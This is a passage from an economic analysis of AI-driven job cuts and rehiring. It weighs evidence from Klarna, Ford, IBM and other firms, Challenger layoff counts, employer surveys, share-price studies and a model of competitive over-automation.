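Klarna kept using the chatbot, however. In November 2025 it said the system was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at the start. The company seems to have kept most of the savings and added staff for customers who want to talk to a person, so "reversal" is too strong a word. No public figure exists for what the change cost.

In June 2026 Ford said it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to teach younger staff and correct its AI tools. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, though other accounts say the 350 include engineers whom Ford promoted. Charles Poon, Ford's head of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by giving AI its design requirements. Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, reports that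 many of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge.

Ford admitted relying too much on AI and too little on experience. Some headlines went further than Ford's statements, claiming that it had replaced hundreds of engineers with AI and was now rehiring them. But a company can rely too much on AI without dismissing anyone because of it. Ford began hiring the engineers around 2023, so the tools that disappointed it must be older than most current AI systems.

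Ford has not published what the 350 engineers cost, but it is probably far less than the cost of poor quality. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the 350 would cost $70 million a year, which Ford would recover by preventing about 1.5% of its recall costs.

The quality results are encouraging but early. In June 2026 Ford came first among mass-market brands in a survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier, and Ford reports that owners had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles. But the survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and JD Power (2026), which runs it, found that quality had improved across the industry. Ford's largest gain was in entertainment and navigation screens, which it attributes to better software. DBusiness' *Ford Tops JD Power Initial Quality Study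 for First Time Since 2010* reports that Ford also credits a 2023 reorganisation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the veterans contributed.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, says the company is already saving hundreds of millions of dollars on recalls and warranties. But Ford's operating chief could not say when the number of recalls would fall, because recalls often concern cars built years earlier. Ford has also expanded its use of AI. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check hoses and electrical connections and alert a worker when they find a fault.

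### Companies that kept the cuts

IBM appears on many lists of firms that reversed a decision to replace staff with AI, but it has not said that its automation failed. Its AI assistant for personnel questions, AskHR, resolves 94% of routine queries, and people deal with the other 6%, according to International Business Times UK. That 6% may have been a large share of the original workload. It would have been 39% if each of those queries took ten times as long as one that AskHR can resolve.

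IBM also plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said that if the company stopped investing in beginners, it would have no supply of experienced people in three to five years. This is the opposite of short-termism, but it is only a plan, and a company can hire more beginners in one department while AI does the work of another.

Salesforce, which sells business software, cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said in 2025 that it needed fewer people because of AI agents, and the company said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other jobs. Salesforce sells the same kind of AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to present the change as a success.

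Block, a payments company, announced in February 2026 that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, who runs it, said the business was strong and AI tools let smaller teams do more. Block had grown very quickly during the pandemic, so it might have cut many of these jobs even without AI.

Neither Salesforce nor Block is publicly known to have restored jobs on a scale close to that of its cuts. This is some evidence that the cuts worked, but outsiders rely mainly on the companies for information about the quality of the work, and Block's cuts are less than a year old.

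### How many job cuts does AI explain?

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer gives AI as the reason, whether or not AI does the work afterwards. The usual source of US figures is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give, but it does not check those reasons or whether the layoffs take place.

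The table combines figures reported in The Washington Times (2026), Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) and *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). The row for July to October is the year's total minus the figures for the other periods.

| Period | Announced US job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | about 1.2 million | nearly 55,000 | 4.5% |
| January to June 2026 | 443,604 | 101,743 | 23% |
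| July to October 2026 | 173,585 | 19,658 | 11% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The share changed even faster from month to month, rising from 7% in January to nearly 40% in May, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026). By October, economic conditions had overtaken AI as the leading reason for the year's cuts, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). AI's capabilities did not rise and fall that quickly, so the swings must partly reflect when a few large employers announced cuts and how they chose to explain them.

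The 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 amount to less than 0.1% of US jobs, but the count excludes posts that companies leave empty when people resign, as Klarna did.

Some economists think employers use AI as an excuse for ordinary job cuts, which critics call "AI washing". By crediting AI, a chief executive can appear to be modernising the company instead of admitting that weak demand has put it in trouble. Fabian Stephany, a sceptic quoted by Outlook Business, doubts that current layoffs result from real gains in efficiency. Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says the wider economy influenced most recent cuts.

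When a company says it cut jobs because of AI, it may also mean that it needed money to pay for AI. According to Boston 25 News, employers cut some jobs in 2026 to free up funds for developing and using it. In that case the company loses the employees' work before any software has replaced it.

In November, consumer goods companies and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI as a reason for job cuts. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, who said these employers were linking AI to long-term plans for how they will work. If so, many of the cuts were based on what companies expect AI to do later.

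### Cutting jobs on a promise

Julie Averill, a former executive at the clothing company Lululemon, uses the term "AI wishing" for cutting jobs on a bet that AI will be able to do the work, according to Fortune (2026). This differs from "AI washing", in which a company uses AI as an excuse for job cuts. A company that uses AI as an excuse may have judged its need for staff correctly, while one that cuts jobs before the software is ready has to manage without either.

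Surveys of executives suggest that AI had changed little by the end of 2025. AI News (2026) summarises a study of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 90% said AI had made no measurable difference to their company's headcount over three years. The executives expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over the next three years. In the UK, they expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from slower hiring.

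*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, in late 2025. At companies with at least 500 employees, AI had reduced employment by 0.01% on average in 2025, but the executives expected a 0.7% reduction in 2026. Half of all the companies said AI would not replace any roles.

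The same executives may overestimate how much AI has helped so far. They thought it had raised output per worker by roughly 2% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied a gain of only about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the extra revenue will come later, or that revenue does not yet reflect better quality. If neither explanation is right, managers who rely on their own impressions will cut too many jobs even if they are not short-sighted.

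This evidence is consistent with early cuts at a minority of companies, mostly large ones, but not with the typical company having already replaced much of its staff.

### What managers do when they hear that AI replaces people

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Melbourne Institute, found that managers were less keen to adopt AI after seeing evidence that it displaces workers. This suggests that they were not simply waiting for proof that AI can replace staff. The experiment randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the US and UK to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One described research on AI's benefits for productivity, another described evidence that AI displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and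 staffing.

The video about displaced workers lowered managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the average of the group that saw the neutral video, compared with half of that group. It also lowered their hiring plans by about 0.2 standard deviations, an effect that was clearer in the US than in the UK. Managers who planned to replace staff with AI would be unlikely to scale back their plans for both.

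On average, the productivity video did not significantly change managers' support for AI, perhaps because more than 70% of them already felt positive about it. It did increase support among managers whose teams rarely used AI.

The experiment measured intentions a few minutes after a video, and the managers had no money at stake. Most were probably too junior to decide on mass layoffs. Merritt and colleagues varied only the information managers received and put none of them under pressure to meet a target. None of the videos focused on companies that had replaced staff and regretted it. The results show that information about AI can change managers' plans, but they don't show whether those plans reflect short-termism or honest misjudgment.

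### How often do companies take people back?

Most figures on rehiring come from companies that sell products or services to employers. Robert Half supplies staff, Careerminds helps dismissed employees find new jobs, and SHL sells tests for job applicants. Orgvue and Visier sell software for planning and analysing a workforce. Several of these companies gain when employers think that layoffs are risky or that hiring is urgent, though this does not make their figures wrong.

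The table draws on WPXI, Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, People Matters (2026), Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) and Jacobs's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short*.

| Company and date | Whom it asked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, US, April 2026 | About 2,000 hiring managers | 32% of those who cut roles after adopting AI had refilled the same or similar ones |
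| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% of those who cut roles had restored the same or very similar ones |
| Orgvue, 2025 | Over 1,000 business leaders | 39% had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of those called it a mistake |
| Orgvue, March 2026 | Organisations, number not reported | 32% of those that dismissed people because of AI had to rehire |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 human resources staff who had made layoffs | 68% of companies with AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the roles |
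| SHL, June to July 2026 | Over 1,000 US workers | Nearly one in five said they had lost a job to AI and been asked back |
| Visier, 2025 | No one: it used employment records of 2.4 million people | 5.3% of laid-off staff returned to their old employer |

Press accounts of the Robert Half survey differ. TechSpot gives 29% of companies, while other outlets give 32% of the managers who had cut jobs, possibly because TechSpot's figure covers only exactly the same roles and the higher one includes similar roles.

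Robert Half has caused some of the confusion by reporting the same figure in two ways. *The AI hiring paradox* says that three in ten employers cut jobs and later restored them, while *Navigating the AI era* says that three in ten of those who cut jobs later restored them. The second version is much more believable, because the first would mean that 30% of all employers had cut jobs because of AI and then changed their minds, yet over 90% of the executives in the four-country study reported no effect on headcount.

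A manager who cut 20 roles and refilled one could also count as having reversed the cuts. Some reversals had little to do with AI's failings. In the Canadian survey, where managers could give more than one reason, 38% said demand had grown and they needed more capacity. The same share said AI had required more human checking than they expected, and about 36% said the old roles had needed institutional knowledge that AI could not replace.

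In Orgvue's survey, 39% of leaders had cut jobs, and 55% of those regretted it, or about 21% of all leaders surveyed. The 55% is often quoted without mentioning that it covers only leaders who had cut jobs. Recruiting News Network (2026) credits the figure to Forrester, a research firm, but most other outlets credit Orgvue.

The Careerminds survey gives the most detail on costs. Of the companies that refilled roles, 30.9% said this cost more than they had saved, 42.4% said they broke even, and 26.7% said they came out ahead. These figures contradict the survey's heading that 75% of organisations found the layoffs "cost more than they saved". The figures are based on the opinions of human resources staff, who may not have seen the full accounts.

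Careerminds surveyed people who had made layoffs within the previous 12 months and found that only 2.1% of companies took more than a year to rehire. It says this shows companies changed their minds quickly, but hardly any of the layoffs were old enough for rehiring to have taken that long, so the survey's design largely explains the low figure.

SHL's result cannot be true of the US workforce as a whole. More than 160 million people work in the US, and a fifth of them is over 30 million. Challenger counted about 210,000 announced job cuts attributed to AI from January 2024 to November 2026. Even if the true number were 20 times higher, SHL's figure would still be far too large. The respondents may have misunderstood the question or included any job loss they connected with AI.

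SHL's questions about the terms on which people would return may be more useful. Only 6.6% of US workers said they would refuse outright, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise and 43% would want job security in writing. If half of the insurer's 100 reviewers came back for 20% more pay, the raises alone would add $1m a year to its costs.

Visier's figure is the most reliable of these because it comes from employment records. It is also the least specific to AI, since it covers all layoffs, and it excludes companies that hire someone new for an old role. Jacobs reports that the rate had been steady for years and had recently begun to rise.

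News articles often present forecasts alongside these findings. Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs attributed to AI. Gartner expects half of the companies that cut customer service jobs because of AI to refill them under other titles by 2027. Both firms sell advice, and it is too early to check their predictions. TechSpot reports that only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced their staff because of AI.

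### What does a reversal prove?

A company can make a good decision and still reverse it. If returning to human reviewers would cost $10m, the insurer whose AI has a 50% chance of failing does better to replace its reviewers immediately than to wait. If 100 such insurers did this, about 50 would bring reviewers back after three years, and many would say they regretted the layoffs, though all 100 would have made the right choice given what they knew at the time. A rehiring rate of 32%, or even 50%, does not show that companies decided badly.

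A reversal can also be a proper way to end a trial, but neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank has said it decided in advance which results would make it stop. In the Careerminds survey, 55.1% of respondents said their company had never formally considered retraining people or moving them to other jobs, which suggests many employers did not plan carefully.

Very quick failures are hard to explain by short-termism alone. Within weeks, Commonwealth Bank had to restore the jobs it had cut, and it gained almost nothing. Even a manager who cared only about that year's profit would have wanted to avoid this. Misjudgment is the better explanation, though a manager in a hurry to save money may also check the facts less carefully. In the Careerminds survey, 53.8% of respondents said a clearer understanding of what AI could do would have helped them decide, which also points to misjudgment.

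Short-termism is a more plausible explanation at Klarna. Siemiatkowski has said that the company gave too much weight to cost, and it was preparing to sell shares on the New York stock exchange, which it did in September 2025. In Stein's model, companies about to sell shares try hardest to raise current profit. But Siemiatkowski is a founder with a large stake, so he would share in any long-term loss, and he changed course before the listing. The timing is consistent with short-term pressure but doesn't prove that it influenced Klarna's decisions.

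The problems at Ford look most like the slow loss of expertise that makes short-termism dangerous. Experienced people left, quality suffered over several years, and Ford then had to find others who could teach. But Ford's poor quality had many other causes, and nobody has shown that its managers foresaw the damage and accepted it to get profits sooner.

Counts of reversals also leave out some of the worst failures. Companies bring staff back when they notice a problem and can afford to fix it. A company that can't afford to rebuild a department keeps its failing system and isn't counted. Neither is a company that has lost the people who would have noticed the errors.

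Most of the surveys also took place too early to detect losses that take years to appear. In the Careerminds survey, 21.4% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles they cut, with no operational issues, but the original insurer, whose losses begin in year 4, would have given the same answer in year 2.

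## Does short-term pressure push firms towards AI or away from it?

Replacing claims reviewers with AI saves money at first but costs money later, so short-sighted managers are likely to do too much of it. Many other uses of AI cost money up front, because a company may have to correct its records, train its staff and reorganise their work before the software is much use. Short-sighted managers are likely to invest too little in these uses, just as many finance chiefs in Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's survey said they might delay a project to protect a quarter's profit.

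Suppose the insurer could keep its 100 reviewers and redesign their work around AI. It would spend $5m a year for two years on training and organizing old claims files, then neither gain nor lose money in year 3. From year 4 to year 10 it would gain $3m a year, because the reviewers would settle claims faster and catch more fraud.

| Present value, $m | Ten years at 8% | Ten years at 20% | First three years only, at 8% |
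|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reviewers | −2.0 | +0.3 | +6.3 |
| Redesign their work | +3.5 | −1.4 | −8.9 |

An owner who counts all ten years at a discount rate of 8% should redesign the work. A manager who uses a rate of 20%, or who ignores everything after year 3, will replace the reviewers. Short-term pressure can therefore change which AI project a company chooses without making it use more or less AI overall.

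Reported profit gives the manager the same incentive. If the insurer expenses the whole $5m, redesigning the work lowers profit by 3.75 cents a share after tax in each of the first two years, while replacing the reviewers immediately adds 3 cents a share to adjusted profit.

### The productivity J-curve

Before generative AI arrived, economists already expected a slow start of this kind. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described a "productivity J-curve" for general purpose technologies, which most industries can use, such as electricity or computers. A company's measured productivity dips after it adopts the technology and later rises well above its starting point, roughly forming a J on a graph.

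Part of the dip occurs because productivity figures don't count everything a company produces. Suppose 100 reviewers normally settle 100,000 claims a year, but one year they spend a tenth of their time correcting old records and learning a new system. They settle 90,000 claims, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But they have also produced reliable records and new skills, which neither the company's accounts nor ordinary productivity figures count as output. The next year they settle 120,000 claims. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the gain over the original level is only a fifth and the company had already paid for it in wages the year before.

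An investor who sees only the 90,000 claims cannot tell whether the insurer is preparing for the future or getting worse at its job. Managers in Stein's model cut this kind of spending first.

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, looked for such a dip at 13,331 listed companies around the world between 2010 and 2025. They used transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. They used a language model to classify whether each company was using or investing in AI or only talking about it, and its classifications matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences. A company counted as an adopter once its calls had shown AI use in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector that had been similar in size, profitability and growth.

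The table shows how much faster or slower adopters grew than the companies paired with them, over roughly the three years after adoption. It separates results from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

| Difference in yearly growth, percentage points | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
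| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |

Before ChatGPT, adopters' revenue lagged, but their hiring did not clearly slow. Rice and Guerrini interpret this as the early part of a J-curve, in which companies accept worse results now for better ones later. After ChatGPT, revenue no longer lagged and employment grew more slowly, which they take as a sign that AI was beginning to do employees' work. The change is modest. After a year, a company with 10,000 employees would have about 70 fewer jobs than otherwise.

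If this interpretation is right, the effect of short-term pressure may have changed direction. A manager who adopted AI in 2019 could expect worse figures for some time, so short-term pressure was a reason to hold back. Since 2022, the average adopter has slowed its hiring without a visible loss of revenue, so the same pressure may now encourage adoption.

Other factors could explain the change. A manager who already plans to cut jobs may start talking about AI on calls to make the cuts sound better. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that such hidden plans could distort their results. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree also complicate these data. Some early adopters had been using AI for well over a year by then, so part of the recovery in revenue may come from investments they made before ChatGPT existed.

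Employment growth slowed most at mid-sized adopters, where it was 1.9 points lower. The slowdown was much smaller, and possibly due to chance, at the smallest and largest adopters. Rice and Guerrini suggest that large companies can absorb the cost of adjusting to AI without employing fewer people. The pattern also fits the earlier evidence that the largest listed companies are the least likely to give up long-term value for short-term targets. But company size affects many things besides short-term pressure, and debt also rose at the mid-sized adopters.

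Another study suggests that the benefits of AI take time and money. Researchers at Ramp, a US payments company, and Revelio Labs, an employment data company, looked at nearly 22,000 US companies, according to Newsbeast's *Αντί για απολύσεις, τελικά η AI φέρνει έκρηξη προσλήψεων*. Among the third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee, the number of office workers rose by 10.2% in the two years after adoption, compared with companies that adopted it later. The increase took at least six to twelve months to appear. The other two-thirds saw no significant change.

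However, almost all the extra jobs were at technology companies, and heavy users of AI tended to be small. A labour economist told the Financial Times that it is hard to isolate AI's effect because fast-growing start-ups buy a lot of it early. Investors in start-ups also expect to wait for profits, so even if AI did cause the growth, a listed company about to miss its forecast might not spend enough, or wait long enough, to grow in the same way.

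### Do short-sighted managers adopt more AI?

There is little direct evidence on which kind of manager adopts AI, and comparing adopters with other companies does not provide it. Some of the closest research is on Chinese listed companies. Researchers score managers' short-sightedness from the language of annual reports, for example by counting phrases about the near future. They have linked higher scores to less green innovation, which often takes years to pay off. This supports the prediction that short-sighted managers avoid projects with early costs, and redesigning work around AI is one.

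The language a company uses is a doubtful measure of short-sightedness, though. A company with a large debt due next month will write about next month even if its managers plan far ahead, and a manager who is about to dismiss a whole department can describe the decision as part of a ten-year transformation.

Researchers often measure Chinese companies' use of AI from their annual reports as well, which creates a further problem if both measures come from the same document. A report full of ambitious plans will tend to score low on short-sightedness and high on AI, even if the company carries out none of them. Counting references to AI also fails to separate software that replaces staff from software that helps them. If short-termism leads companies to dismiss more people and train fewer, the two effects could cancel out in the count.

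A better test would use vesting dates, as Edmans, Fang and Lewellen did. If short-termism drives AI-attributed layoffs, companies should announce more of them, and spend less on training people to work with AI, in quarters when a large executive equity award vests. If misjudgment is the cause, vesting dates should make no difference.

### Do investors reward AI job cuts?

A chief executive who wants to sell shares at a high price has a reason to announce AI job cuts only if investors like them. Researchers usually measure investors' reaction with an event study. They take the change in a company's share price over a short period around an announcement and subtract the change they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved. If the insurer's shares fall by 3% on a day when similar shares fall by 2%, the reaction to the insurer's own news is about −1%. Averaging over many announcements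 removes much of the remaining random variation.

The average share-price reaction to AI layoffs is close to zero, according to Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). He and his colleagues collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US listed companies over five years. Some shares jumped, including Block's, but the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of cases.

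Ma concludes that investors see significant hidden costs in these layoffs, but the numbers support a weaker conclusion. Even if layoffs had no effect on share prices, about half the reactions would be negative by chance, and others would be close to zero. Investors may also have expected the cuts, in which case the price had already changed before the announcement.

Ma's explanation of the hidden costs concerns employees' attitudes to AI. He and his colleagues analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and productivity was higher at companies whose staff felt better about AI. Inc. Russia adds that employees' attitudes to AI worsened sharply after layoffs linked to it. Managers' optimism, measured from about 10,000 earnings calls, had no significant link to results.

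If frightened employees avoid the tools or use them badly, a company that cuts jobs to profit from AI may get less out of it. This would be another delayed cost that doesn't show up in the first year's savings. But productive companies may simply have happier employees, and employees who write reviews are not a random sample of the workforce.

Ma also found that AI layoffs became more common as companies announced more AI investment. He attributes this to pressure on managers to show a quick return, and some companies cut jobs first to free up money for the investment. That is consistent with short-termism, but layoff and investment announcements could also both have become more common because AI improved and companies talked about it more.

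Analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs found a more negative reaction. Clifford (2025) explains in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that investors used to welcome layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring. In 2025, however, shares fell by an average of 2% after companies announced layoffs they attributed to harmless causes such as automation. The analysts suspect that investors did not believe the explanation. Companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs than others in their industries, and slower growth in profit.

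A fall in the share price does not show that the layoffs were a mistake. They may have been a sensible response to trouble that investors had not known about, and the price would then fall because of the trouble. For the same reason, a rise would not show that the AI could do the work.

The most widely reported figure comes from the US broadcaster CNBC, which followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, according to the business newsletter Briefs. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average. e15's *Velké firmy nahradily zaměstnance umělou inteligencí, investoři je za to potrestali* reports that the shares that rose had gained less on average.

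This is a count of share prices and not an event study, for several reasons:

- It did not subtract movements in the rest of the market, which had been reaching record highs, or in the companies' own industries.
- The periods were unequal. Salesforce announced its cuts in September 2025 and Nike in January 2026, so CNBC measured one over about eight months and the other over about four.
- News reports describe the sample as companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but it includes Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers that is not in the index.

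Even without these problems, 13 falls out of 23 would be weak evidence, because if each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 would fall about a third of the time. Other news also affects the price more over longer periods. Nike's shares fell about 35% after it cut nearly 800 distribution jobs, but those jobs were too small a part of the company to explain much of the fall.

Investors also had mixed short-term reactions when Chinese listed companies announced that they were adopting AI, according to an undergraduate thesis (Chen, 2026). Companies that developed the AI themselves gained at first but did not keep the gain.

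Announcing AI layoffs does not reliably raise a company's share price. This weakens the version of the short-termism explanation in which executives announce cuts to raise the price and then sell their shares. It does not rule out short-termism, because managers can also benefit when a lower wage bill helps them reach a profit forecast or earn a bonus. In Stein's model, managers inflate profits even though investors are not fooled. Event studies also miss companies that stop hiring without announcing it.

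### Job cuts and returns inside the company

Companies' own estimates do not suggest that cutting jobs raises the return on AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all from companies with yearly revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% said their company had reduced its workforce. That share was nearly the same among companies reporting higher returns on the technology and those reporting modest gains or losses.

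Return on investment here means what the company gained from the technology compared with what it spent, and does not include changes in the share price. Gartner concludes that layoffs "may create budget room, but they do not create return." It recommends spending more on skills and on redesigning jobs.

The survey does not establish this, because it compares companies at one moment. A company with poor returns might have done even worse without the cuts. The published result also covers only how many companies cut jobs, so a company that dismissed 1% of its staff counts the same as one that dismissed 30%. The cuts may have had other causes. Gartner sells advice on how to adopt AI, so it benefits when companies believe that dismissing people is not enough.

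Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies usually cut jobs because AI has already succeeded. If that were so, the companies with high returns should have cut jobs more often.

### Data centres and patient investors

Technology companies are spending heavily on data centres that may take years to pay for themselves, which seems to contradict the idea that investors punish long-term projects. The New Indian Express (2026) reports that Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing power, has announced plans to invest around $50 billion in AI infrastructure. Investors who cared only about the next few quarters would probably not tolerate such spending.

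This is good evidence against the popular complaint about impatient investors, but weaker evidence against Stein's argument, because investors can see a data centre. The accounts also spread a data centre's cost over several years, unlike the cost of training. If Oracle wrote off $50 billion of equipment evenly over five years (a period chosen only for illustration), its pre-tax profit would fall by $10 billion a year.

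A high share price does not prove that investors are patient either. Some may buy because they expect the price to rise next month. Others may expect quick profits, since a company can start renting out computing power as soon as a data centre opens.

Heavy spending on equipment can even increase the short-term pressure to cut staff. Oracle says it cut 21,000 jobs in a year, according to Newsbeast. If each job cost $150,000 (also an invented figure), the cuts would save about $3.2 billion a year. That would pay for only about 6% of a $50 billion investment, but it would offset nearly a third of the yearly write-off in the example. The job cuts could therefore raise reported profit far more than they help pay for the data centres.

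Meta began laying off 8,000 people in 2026 as it moved investment towards AI, according to CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026). Greg Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told CBS News that companies were trying to reduce labour costs while their AI investment grew rapidly, but he was not sure that technology was replacing the people who left. Goldman Sachs found that companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending and debt, which also suggests that firms were cutting labour costs while investing more. A company can therefore make long-term capital investments while cutting staff for short-term savings.

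### When investors use AI

Investors have also adopted AI, which may change what they pay attention to. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You studied US mutual funds from 2010 to 2023. They treated a fund as an AI user from the quarter it first hired a manager with AI expertise.

One study inferred what information a fund had gathered from how well its trades predicted changes in companies' earnings. After funds adopted AI, their trades became better at predicting changes one to four quarters ahead and worse at predicting those nine to twelve quarters ahead. The funds also traded more, with average yearly turnover rising from about 60% of a fund's holdings to 81%. This implies that the typical holding period fell from around 20 months to 15.

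Huang and You give two reasons why funds that use AI shift towards the short term. An AI system can learn from many short-term forecasts, but has far fewer independent examples of what happens to a company over three years. A fund can also profit within weeks from knowing next quarter's earnings, while a bet on earnings two years away ties up money and exposes the fund to many unrelated shocks. Huang and You use "short-termism" to mean that funds sensibly use AI where it works best. This differs from managerial myopia because the funds are not giving up larger gains.

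Funds that use AI might choose different companies, so Huang and You repeated the comparison using only shares that a fund held both before and after adoption, and found the same result. The result was stronger after two advances that made AI more useful to investors: the transformer (an AI design published in 2017) and satellite images of companies' sites. However, most of the data predate generative AI. Newer systems can read long reports and might be better at judging a company's distant prospects.

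The change seems to affect companies too. Where AI-using funds owned more of a company's shares, the share price contained more information about near-term earnings and less about long-term prospects. The company's investment also followed its share price less closely, possibly because managers found the price a less useful guide.

This could increase the pressure on managers. In the earlier example of Stein's model, if investors raised their forecasts by 30 cents instead of 20 for each extra dollar of profit, the manager would give up $1.65 next year for a dollar now, instead of $1.50. Huang and You did not measure how strongly investors extend current profits into the future, so this is only a possibility. But AI could also reduce the pressure by helping investors notice that a company's best employees are leaving or that its customers are complaining more.

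### Which uses of AI short-term pressure favours

Short-term pressure should favour AI that cuts the wage bill quickly and needs little preparation, especially when the later losses are hard to see. It should discourage AI projects whose main cost is employees' time. Large investments in equipment differ because investors can see them and firms spread their cost over several years in their accounts.

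| Use of AI | Profit at first | What investors can see | Likely effect of short-term pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting AI and cutting staff | Rises, at least on adjusted figures | The saving, but not the lost expertise | Too much |
| Training staff and redesigning their work | Falls | Higher costs, but little of the benefit | Too little |
| Building data centres | Falls gradually as the company writes off the cost | The investment itself | Unclear |

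The evidence is strongest for the second row, which is supported by the survey of finance chiefs and the vesting study. Companies that adopted AI before ChatGPT also went through a period of slower revenue growth, which an impatient manager would want to avoid. The first row rests mainly on the timing of the savings and losses. Slower hiring at adopters since 2022 is consistent with it, but hiring would also slow if AI were simply doing the work well.

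The distinction may also fade as AI improves. If a new system needs less training and fewer changes to how people work, the dip in the J-curve becomes shallower, and managers under pressure have less reason to avoid useful projects. But a system that is easy to install also lets a company cut staff sooner, before learning what they know.

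## Would far-sighted firms make the same choice?

A firm that plans ten years ahead can still replace too many people with AI if part of the cost falls on other firms or on workers. It may also do so because customers would leave if it held back. Making managers more patient would do little to fix either problem.

### Lost wages are also lost sales

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces workers with AI, they have less to spend, and some of the lost spending would have gone to the firm's competitors. The firm keeps the whole saving on wages but bears only part of the loss in sales.

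In the model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate, and one person does each task. Automating a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Firms start with the easiest tasks, and k measures how quickly the rest become harder to integrate. Each lost job reduces spending on the industry's products by l. This loss depends on how much of their pay workers spend on those products and how much lost pay they recover through new jobs or benefits.

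The firms share customers' spending equally, so each bears only l/N of the sales its own layoffs destroy. It automates until the saving on the next task, less this share, equals the extra cost of integration. The share of tasks it automates is therefore:

(s − l/N)/k

If the firms together chose the level that maximised their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and automate:

(s − l)/k

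The gap between the two is l(1 − 1/N)/k.

Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their pay on the industry's products, and they recover 30% of any pay they lose. Automating a task then saves a firm 70% of the wage (s = 0.70) and reduces spending on the industry's products by 35% of the wage (l = 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35). If k is 1 and there are five firms, each automates 63% of its tasks, although 35% would maximise their joint profit.

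The table shows one firm's profit per original job if the wage is $100,000, compared with a market in which nobody automates.

| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6,125 | −$1,715 |
| This firm automates 63% | +$10,045 | +$2,205 |

Whatever the others do, the firm earns $3,920 more by automating 63%. But when all five do so, each gains $2,205 instead of $6,125. Stein's model of inflated profits also led to a prisoner's dilemma, but in that model managers cared too much about the current share price. Here every firm knows exactly what its layoffs will do to sales, and the model covers only one period, so managers cannot be neglecting the future.

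More competition widens the gap. With the same figures, a monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, two firms 52.5% each, and twenty firms 68% each. As the number of firms grows, the share approaches 70%, at which point lost sales and integration costs use up the entire saving.

Real firms compete repeatedly, so patient ones might limit automation for fear that rivals would retaliate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this would work, because firms cannot easily see how much their rivals automate, and cannot easily undo automation they have already paid for. If firms openly agreed to limit automation, each would be tempted to break the agreement, which might also count as a cartel under competition law.

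### How far the assumptions matter

Few people spend half their pay on what their own industry sells. If insurance workers spend 5% of their pay on insurance, the gap in the example shrinks from 28 percentage points to less than 3. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that studying a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs reduce sales in other industries too. These lost sales could matter a great deal if many industries cut jobs at once, but they are a weak explanation for one insurer's decision.

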